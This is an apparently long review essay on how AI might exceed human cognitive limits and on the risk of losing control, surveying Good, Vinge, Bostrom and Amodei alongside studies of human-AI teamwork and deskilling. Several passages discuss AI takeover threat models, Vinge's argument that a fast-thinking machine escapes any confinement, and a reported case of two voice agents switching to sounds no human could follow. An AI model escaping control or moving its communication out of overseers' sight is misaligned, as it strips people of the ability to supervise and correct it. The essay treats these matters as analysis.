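# Transcending Human Cognitive Limits Through AI: The Promised Gains and the Risk of Losing Control

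## What is promised, what is feared, and where does AI stand?

Human thought has limits that schooling cannot remove. A brain works at a fixed speed and can hold only a few things in mind at once. It takes decades to train, and most of what it has learned is lost when it dies. Many researchers and company heads expect artificial intelligence (AI) to lift these limits, partly by helping people think and partly by thinking for them, and so to speed up science and lengthen lives. Many of the same people fear that machines able to do this would escape human control, and some of them think everyone could die. Mathematicians who worked on the first computers voiced both the hope and the fear in the 1950s.

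### The terms, and the trouble with "AGI"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world, for example by booking a flight rather than explaining how to book one. Alignment is how closely a system pursues what its developers and users intend. A very capable system can still be badly aligned.

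Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Some writers use the term more broadly. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, includes everything from people passively giving up oversight to systems actively undermining it. A company that stops checking its models' work but could start again has lost some control under the broader definition, but not under the narrower one.

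"AGI" causes more confusion than other terms. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by METR, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 2023 framework from Google DeepMind has five levels, from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person at non-physical tasks) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person), and places ChatGPT at the lowest. Other definitions are purely financial, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy. These seem the least useful for judging what a machine can do, since a firm could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, and a general system could earn little if competitors gave theirs away.

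*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to define artificial general intelligence, which it describes as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI models on ten abilities, worth ten points each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of testing. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and remember it.

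The mathematics component covers only arithmetic through calculus, so proving a new theorem would not raise a model's score. Because the components are weighted equally, a system that surpassed every living mathematician but forgot what it learned yesterday would score at most 90%, short of the 100% that counts as AGI. The score also leaves out the ability to act alone, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that Hendrycks and his co-authors never state whether success under human prompting is enough. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human yardstick, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That is a fair objection to the word "general", but it has less force against the comparison with people, because whether machines can outthink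 or replace people depends on that comparison.

Under DeepMind's framework, ChatGPT already counted as the lowest grade of AGI, while under the psychologists' test the much stronger GPT-5 was little more than halfway to AGI. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define AGI differently.

### Seventy years of the same double claim

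The fear of losing control to machines is slightly older than the hope of gaining from them. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the fear to 1951, when the British computing pioneer Alan Turing said that people should at some stage expect the machines "to take control". Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, then combined the fear with the hope. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", and that the result would be either Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people, a problem now called alignment. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be a single such machine, under the United Nations, because he feared that several would come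 into conflict.

The version that everyone quotes is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs in three steps:

- Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
- Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
- Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

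On Good's argument, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. The passage contains no argument that improvements would keep coming quickly. An intelligence explosion requires each generation of machines to find the next improvement about as easy as the last, or easier. Whether that would happen is an empirical question that Good's definitions cannot settle.

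Good also attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that writers often leave out this condition, along with the opening claim of Good's paper that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, then 82, suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from holding the machines back.

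Competition was already central to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working. His best case included immortality, or at least a lifetime as long as the universe's, and his worst included human extinction, which he thought might not be the scariest possibility. He went beyond Good by explaining why competition might undermine safety. Rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so people competing for money or military advantage would favour the dangerous model.

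Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the fullest case for the gains in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected people to merge with their machines and defeat ageing, and he predicted the Singularity for 2045, though he also gave the dangers a chapter. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, focused mainly on the dangers in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how anyone could control a machine much cleverer than its makers, and argued that people might get only one attempt. He also thought the gains were enormous, which was partly why failure would be such a great loss.

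The two books reached a mass audience largely in simplified form. Urban (2015), in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a long Wait But Why blog post subtitled "Our Immortality or Our Extinction", opens with a line from Bostrom about a problem on which "quite possibly the entire future of humanity depends". Urban's most useful distinction is between speed and quality. A chimpanzee's brain running thousands of times faster would still not produce what a human brain can, and a superintelligence might differ from people in the same way. Vinge had earlier made the same point with a dog. Urban then draws intelligence as a staircase with many steps above the human one. The staircase illustrates the claim but gives no evidence that the higher steps exist or that a machine could climb them in hours. His two outcomes also leave out anything in between, such as a richer and healthier world in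 which people gradually stop deciding much.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote the best-known recent statements of both the hope and the fear. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he avoids the term AGI, which he dislikes, and writes of "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and its owners can run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition falls between AGI and superintelligence, since such a system would be better than the best individuals in most fields, though perhaps not vastly better.

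The 2024 essay describes what such a country might achieve in five to ten years if everything goes right. It covers physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and government, and the meaning of work. Its best-known forecast is that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in that time. Amodei is more careful than Urban about what intelligence can achieve. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics and asks how much progress an extra unit of thinking ability brings when everything else stays the same. He argues that experiments, missing data, laws and physics would hold the geniuses back at first, but that they would later find ways around many of these obstacles.

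Amodei's companion essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared on 26 January 2026 and runs to about 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). Amodei keeps the 2024 definition word for word, but now asks what a national security adviser should worry about if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere around 2027.

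Amodei gives five answers. The country might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might hire its citizens, or a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country of this kind could cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth, and the pace of change could destabilise societies in unforeseen ways. Only the first of these is loss of control in the strict sense. In the others, people do the damage or fail to adapt. Amodei rejects the view that AI will inevitably seek power, which he thinks rests on "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives", and he also rejects the view that trained machines simply do as their makers ask. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively. He is gloomiest about politics, writing that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain it at all. Vinge made the same point, as did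 Good late in life, but Amodei runs a company that is competing in the race, so the conclusion is also convenient for him.

People who worry more than Amodei does have criticized the essays. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that "autonomy risks" is too mild a phrase for what he would call AI takeover. He also disputes the claim that pessimists assume an AI that pursues only one narrow goal. He argues that power is as useful for a hundred goals as for one, so the number of goals makes no difference.

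His other, deeper objection is that a country of geniuses would immediately start building better AI, so it makes little sense to imagine it staying at genius level for years. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection to the first essay. Amodei had anticipated it in a footnote, where he says he expects AI to help create stronger AI, but with a smaller effect than people imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish. This is the same gap as in Good's argument, and neither side has closed it. If the critics are right, both essays understate how quickly AI would move beyond genius level.

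### Why the useful abilities are hard to supervise

People both hope for and fear the same kind of AI because the abilities that would make it useful would also make it hard to supervise. This is true of each ability in Amodei's definition. A system that knows more biology than any biologist can find a drug that no biologist would have found, but for the same reason, no biologist can easily tell whether its reasoning is sound. If it can order materials and direct experiments itself, it saves its users work, but it can also do damage without a person having to act on its output. At fifty times human speed, it can do about a hundred days of work over a weekend, leaving a supervisor to review all those decisions on Monday. Running millions of copies multiplies the output, but any flaw in the original is present in every copy.

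Developers could build only tools that lack the worrying abilities, and some of these tools are extremely valuable. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, won its creators a Nobel Prize, and it has no goals to pursue in the world. But Amodei bases his forecast for biology on a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, gets them done and invents new methods, and he expects far less from AI that only analyses data. If he is right about where the large gains lie, developers who avoid the dangerous abilities will miss most of the benefit.

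The overlap does not show that control must fail. In the 2026 essay, Amodei locates the danger in a combination of "intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability". Coherence here means the ability to stick to an aim through a long task, and it rises as models take on longer work. Customers pay for the first three, and the dispute is over whether poor controllability comes with them. Vinge thought it did. He argued that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers will eventually find a way out, whatever the locks. Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine such machines and still use their results safely. Amodei thinks controllability depends on how developers train their models and inspect what happens inside them. He considers the present methods closer to growing something than to building it, but thinks hard work can probably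 make them good enough.

### What the strongest models can do in December 2026

For most of their history, these arguments were about hypothetical machines. When Amodei wrote in January 2026, some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing almost all their coding to AI, and models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems in mathematics. He cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, could do about four hours' worth of human work with 50% reliability. He thought powerful AI might be one or two years away. Mowshowitz replied soon afterwards and gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

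Eleven months later, the January description is out of date. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work as agents, alone or in large teams. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. The process Good described, in which machines help design their successors, has therefore begun, with people still involved.

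AI now meets the part of Amodei's definition about proving unsolved theorems. It partly meets the part about working alone for long stretches, since a day's work is now common but a month's is not. The definition also requires more skill than the best humans have at everything a person can do through a computer, and nobody has yet shown a model like that. Current AI is harder to place on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because they scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and proving new theorems would not raise a model's score.

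## Which limits of human thought could machines escape?

A cognitive bottleneck is a limit of human thought, such as speed or working memory, that restricts what a person or a field can achieve. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured several, and some are tighter than most people would guess. Current AI systems far exceed a few of these limits but have only partly escaped others. They also have troublesome limits that people lack.

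### Speed of thought

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people turn information into behaviour at about 10 bits per second, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They work out how many different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes the keys. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second.

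Slow fingers might explain that result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Specifying one arrangement among all possible ones takes 65 bits, so the rate was about 12 bits per second. Memorising a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds comes to 18 bits per second, and memorising binary digits for five minutes comes to 5 bits per second. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second.

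The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. The same survey gives 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech, but only 13 for listening to English. Much of this gap depends on how far each calculation corrects for the predictability of language. The estimate is probably accurate to within a factor of five, which is enough for a comparison with machines.

A more serious criticism concerns what the number covers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit seems to apply only to deliberate thought. The two argue that unconscious control of movement occupies most neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information. For conscious tasks, however, Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a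 new study*, 2025). Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies on fixed tasks, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible. The first objection matters little for a comparison with machines that write and reason. Jiang's could matter more, but nobody has yet measured such a stream.

People also pursue only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the reason for this limit is "a deep mystery".

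A machine's rate is easier to measure. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word and averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the model writes about 40 words per second. By the calculation used for the typist, that is 200 bits per second, or twenty times the typist's rate. A company can also run thousands of such streams at once. But this rate doesn't measure how fast a model thinks, since it may write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that an expert sees immediately. The advantage is therefore less than twentyfold on some tasks and far greater on tasks that many copies can share.

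Comparing the hardware directly tells us less. Neurons in the cortex fire a few times a second on average, while a computer chip switches billions of times a second. For the brain's total computing power, *Artificial Stupidity* gives one estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, scaled up from what a robot needs to detect edges in an image, and an upper figure of 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second from Bostrom. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, does about 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations per second, so a brain would equal between a tenth of one chip and a hundred chips. On either estimate, large data centres passed the brain's raw computing power years ago, so the remaining gaps probably come from how brains and machines use their operations. The brain still uses far less power, about 20 watts compared with as much as 700 for a single H100.

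### Working memory

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarised evidence that people can hold about seven items in mind for a short time. Nelson Cowan's review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), treats the seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and puts the real limit at about four "chunks". A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one. In an example from *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, the twelve digits 911 007 101 123 are only four chunks for someone who finds each group meaningful. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* notes that items in short-term memory last only 15 to 20 seconds unless people rehearse them.

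One common test uses coloured squares. The participant briefly sees *N* squares, then a blank screen, then the squares again, and has to decide whether one marked square has changed colour. Suppose the participant remembers *k* of the squares. The marked square is one of those with probability *k/N*, and then the answer is right. Otherwise the participant guesses and is right half the time. The chance of spotting a real change (*H*) and the chance of correctly reporting no change (*C*) should therefore both equal ½ + *k*/2*N*. Adding the two and rearranging gives

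*k* = *N*(*H* + *C* − 1).

Someone who gets 75% right on both kinds of trial with eight squares has a capacity of 8 × 0.5 = 4.

Some researchers still find a working memory capacity of six or seven, usually with tasks that allow a longer look. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, gave the same people both kinds of task and found that the scores correlated and the average capacities differed by about one unit. They suggest that people spend one unit of attention on the procedure in the squares task, a unit that Cowan's count leaves out.

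For machines, the nearest equivalent is the context window, the amount of text that a model can consult at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, and EconoTimes' *NEAR AI Catalog Entry...* (2026) reports the same for its successor, Fable 5.2. The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because a context window is like a large desk with every page lying open, which people can also use. A model can directly compare any two passages in the window, but it may not identify which comparison is worth making, and earlier models often missed facts in the middle of long inputs. Models have clearly escaped the limit on holding material, but it is less clear how many pieces they can relate to one another at once.

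### Reading and recall

People read non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute and forget most of what they read. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap thumb drive.

Stanford University's AI Index counted about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, according to *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026). Suppose a scientist wants them all read and each summarized in 500 words. Assume that each paper has 6,000 words and that a working year has 2,000 hours. The prices below are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*: $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The writing speeds are those of the fast typist and of Opus 5.

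| Task | One person | A model |
|---|---|---|
| Read 480 million words | 33,600 hours, or about 17 working years | 640 million tokens, about $5,100 |
| Write 40 million words of summaries | 5,600 hours, or nearly 3 working years | 53 million tokens, about $2,100; 12 days for one copy, under 3 hours for 100 copies |

(Models read much faster than they write, so writing takes most of the time. Any reasoning that the model writes out before each summary would add to the cost and the time.)

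Even a scientist who narrowed their reading to 5,000 papers a year would need slightly more than a full working year to read them, leaving no time for research.

No single copy of the model has read the whole field either. One context window holds about 125 of these papers, and the summaries alone would fill more than fifty windows. Some material therefore has to be left out when information is passed on, and a link between two distant papers can be lost with it. Such links can be valuable. In 1986 Don Swanson connected research on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had linked fish oil to the disorder directly. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the case to argue that hypotheses can lie hidden in the literature because no human can read and integrate all the relevant papers. Models make it much easier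 to look for such hypotheses, but reading every paper once doesn't guarantee finding them.

### Years of training and the burden of knowledge

Scientists have to learn what is already known in a field before they can add to it. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that this gets harder with each generation because knowledge accumulates. People can respond by studying for longer or by mastering a narrower area, but narrow specialists then have to work in teams.

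Jones tested this using US patent records and inventors' ages. Each decade, the average age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years and the average team grew by about 17%. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields.

These trends could have other causes, since cheaper communication makes large teams easier to run and employers may demand more degrees. But Jones compared fields over the same period and found larger teams and narrower specialists where inventions drew on a deeper stock of knowledge, which cheaper communication can't easily explain. His model also made a less obvious prediction, that age at first invention would hardly vary between fields, because people entering a deeper field specialise more instead of studying longer. The data matched this prediction. Patents are an incomplete record of invention, but the mechanism seems sound, and Jones thought it might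 partly explain why each researcher now contributes less to economic growth.

A single training process covers chemistry, contract law and Portuguese, and every copy of the model starts with all of that knowledge. Where a field's knowledge is written down, models have largely escaped the burden that Jones described, but much of it is unwritten. King thinks people remain better at the tacit side of experimental work, and at choosing questions that are important rather than merely tractable.

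### Slow communication, and minds that nobody can copy

Specialists who work in teams have to explain things to each other, and speech carries only about 39 bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite measurements showing that this rate is about the same in 17 languages, because the faster languages pack less information into each syllable. Communication gets harder as teams grow, because *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five people have 10 possible one-to-one conversations, and fifty have 1,225. People also mean different things by the same words. One study that Xie and Alanwar describe found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others shared their own. Brain implants probably won't make communication faster, since Zheng and Meister expect them to carry thoughts no faster than a telephone does.

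Machines need not communicate as slowly as people do. Xie and Alanwar describe a hackathon demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents, after discovering that they were both AIs, switched from English to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. Copies of the same model can communicate even faster, because one copy can pass another everything in its context window, and the second can then continue from the same point. People find these exchanges harder to check. Keeping agents to ordinary language slows them down but lets a supervisor read what they send each other.

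The biggest difference is that machines can be copied. A hospital that wants a second brilliant surgeon has to find another student and wait more than a decade, and when a surgeon dies, much of the skill is lost. A trained model is a file, so its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. King expects thousands of AI scientists to work together on single problems.

Running more copies of an AI in parallel can speed up a project only so much, though. If a share *s* of the project has to happen in sequence, *n* copies speed it up by a factor of 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*). If a tenth of the work is sequential, a hundred copies make the project about nine times as fast, and even a million make it less than ten times as fast. In laboratory science, the sequential part is often the experiment. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific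 Discovery*, expect testing to become the bottleneck as ideas become almost effortless to generate.

### The limits machines bring with them

Unlike people, current models mostly don't learn from their work automatically. Developers normally freeze a model's internal settings when training ends, so whatever it picks up during a job disappears unless someone saves it. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), the model came out on 17 November 2026 with knowledge that stopped on 18 May. It has to search for anything that happened in those six months. Agents can keep notes and reread them, which works quite well for facts but is a poor substitute for the manual skill and judgement a person gains from six months in a laboratory. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories, in the test by Hendrycks et al., reflected this weakness, which longer context windows don't remove.

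Models also make mistakes that are hard to predict. People make plenty of mistakes too, but their colleagues usually know which kinds to expect. Jedlička lists hallucination (confident statements that are false), reasoning that outsiders can't inspect, and limited robustness as weaknesses of models. Even small error rates matter in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time. Real agents catch some of their errors, which is partly why they can now finish a day's work.

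Models need far more data than people do. By age 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, which Xie and Alanwar estimate is three to five orders of magnitude less than a large model trains on. This matters little for popular subjects, but the text needed to learn about rare diseases or unpublished techniques may not exist. Computing power also costs money, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

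The last of these limits comes from the greatest advantage. If one copy of a model misses a flaw in a proof or a drug trial, the other copies are likely to miss it too. Suppose each of five reviewers misses a flaw 20% of the time. If they miss flaws independently, all five will miss it in about one case in 3,000, but if they are copies with exactly the same blind spot, all five will miss it in one case in five.

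Most real cases lie somewhere in between. When every pair of reviewers has errors with correlation *r*, averaging the judgements of *n* reviewers is worth only as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two independent reviewers. With 0.1, they are worth about ten. (These correlations are only illustrations, and the true ones will vary from task to task.)

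Developers can make copies differ by giving them different instructions, tools or sources, and users can add models from other companies. This helps, but the companies train their models on much of the same text. Xie and Alanwar report research in which alignment training narrowed the range of concepts that models used, and no model matched the diversity of a human population. Tomašev and colleagues list "cognitive monoculture" among the current limitations of AI scientists. One benefit of uniformity is that a developer who finds a flaw can correct it in every copy at once, which no medical school can do for its graduates. But somebody has to find the flaw first, and more copies of the same model may not help much with that.

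### The objection that intelligence is not one quantity

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that every mind is specialised for particular problems, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. He therefore rejected the idea of a single scale on which machines could exceed human intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result which implies that, averaged over all possible problems, no method of solving them beats any other. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from their culture and tools, so a better brain on its own would achieve less than enthusiasts expect.

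In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this standard, a program that masters chess after millions of games may be highly skilled without being very intelligent.

Recent tests give the objection some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own combined index of AI ability. Kan and colleagues tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering, an unevenness that a single score would hide.

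The theorem is weaker support than it looks, because it gives equal weight to every possible problem, including the vast majority that have no pattern. The problems people care about come from one world with a lot of shared structure, so methods that work on one often work on others. The point about culture also applies to machines, because models train on the written part of human culture and can use many of the same tools.

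Chollet's own ARC puzzles require the solver to work out unfamiliar rules, so memorised knowledge helps little. Jedlička reports that models have improved greatly on them but still trail people on some tasks. The best models have since closed most of the gap on the newest version. These results make it hard to maintain that models only repeat skills they already had, though they don't show that intelligence is a single quantity.

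A machine can be far ahead of humans in reading speed, memory span, years of training and number of copies, each measured in its own units, while remaining clumsy in a laboratory. The case for escaping human limits therefore doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. Nor does Good's argument, which requires only that machines become better at designing machines.

The objection is stronger against the step from "better at many things" to "better at everything", because most jobs need several abilities and the weakest can hold back the rest. If a model reads a whole field's literature in an afternoon but can't reliably judge which of its conclusions are sound, people have to do it, and the pace of the work depends largely on how fast they can.

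## Do people become more capable, or do machines think in their place?

"Transcending human limits" can mean three things. A person may think better with AI as a tool. A person's brain may be enhanced or connected to a machine. Or a machine may do the thinking and give people the result. In that third case, people do not become more capable, though they may be much better off.

### What a person adds to a strong model

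*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most of the research on chatbots. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

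Whether people and AI did better together depended heavily on which was stronger alone. In one set of experiments, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people managed only 55%, and together they scored 69%, worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

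Simple arithmetic gives another reason. Suppose a model is right with probability *a*, and its user corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overrules a share *w* of its right answers. The user changes the accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*.

A user who corrects 30% of an AI model's errors but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones will raise a 70% accurate model to about 75%, but lower a 95% accurate model to about 92%. The user is equally skilled in both cases, but the better model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. In practice, the user may also get worse. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven clinical cases in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI made people less willing to correct it.

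Generative AI has not changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to repeat the review on 420 newer papers, nearly all of which were not in the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The 0.35 figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to cover models that are already old.

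*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) provides the best evidence that people add something. Riedl and Weidmann analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and the pairs did better than either. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. Answering the questions well and working well with AI were partly separate skills, and people who were better at inferring what the model knew benefited more from it.

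*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds instead that the same model, GPT-4o, does better alone than the human-AI team. It attributes this to people misjudging how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own and how much to trust it. A simulated rule with properly calibrated trust recovered only about 2.6 percentage points. Both results concern a model from 2024, and people have much less room to correct today's models on questions with a single right answer.

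Diagnostic accuracy in medicine depends heavily on how doctors and models combine their judgements. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, covers a trial in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 had better answers available but mostly didn't use them. Yet *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that mixed groups of doctors and models beat individual doctors, single models, and groups of only doctors or only models. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, which reports data from more than 40,000 diagnoses, people and models make systematically different errors, and these cancel out. Running many copies of one model does not provide this benefit.

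The difference is probably that the members of these groups judged independently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one in which a person and an AI decide separately and another person settles any disagreement. Deciding separately worked better, except where the people were no more accurate than a coin flip. People who saw the advice were not good enough at telling good advice from bad, and overall they relied on it too little.

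### What a person adds to automated research

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers. Research also requires deciding which questions are worth asking, and the evidence on that is more favorable to people.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent at Meta built tests for other AI agents. The tests were meant to be both valid and hard, and a lower score indicates a harder test. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in building them, scored 98 out of 100 on the test the agent designed without human help. On a test of judging replies to peer reviewers, it scored 83 when a person had given the agent one sentence of direction, and 66 when the person had written a detailed specification and chosen the sources. Detailed help made less difference on another subject, where the scores were 91 and 84. The comparison between brief and detailed direction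 is more reliable than the unaided score, which comes from a single run in which the agent chose its own subject.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found that AI research agents did no better when they started from an experienced human researcher's idea. They compared thirty runs that started this way with thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had already chosen the failures to fix and the benchmarks that defined success, and the agents only had to raise the score.

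*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a third case, between the other two, in which people steered AI agents for a month. Their interpretations of the results helped more than the methods they proposed. The largest gain came after the researcher noticed that one of the six metrics in the official score had stayed at zero. This suggests that people now add most by deciding what counts as success and noticing when something looks wrong, and least by proposing methods. Jedlička likewise thinks the scientist's role can shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Judging success and spotting problems both require expertise, which raises the question of where future experts will get it.

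### Whether people lose the skills they stop using

The most cited evidence of lost skill is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced a tool that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

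*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a specialist's review of the study, gives good reasons for caution. The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and the patients in the two periods differed in sex and sedation. The researchers adjusted for the differences they measured but could not adjust for others. They also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure did not change.

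A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% afterwards, but adjusting for differences between patients removed almost all of the remaining gain over the starting level.

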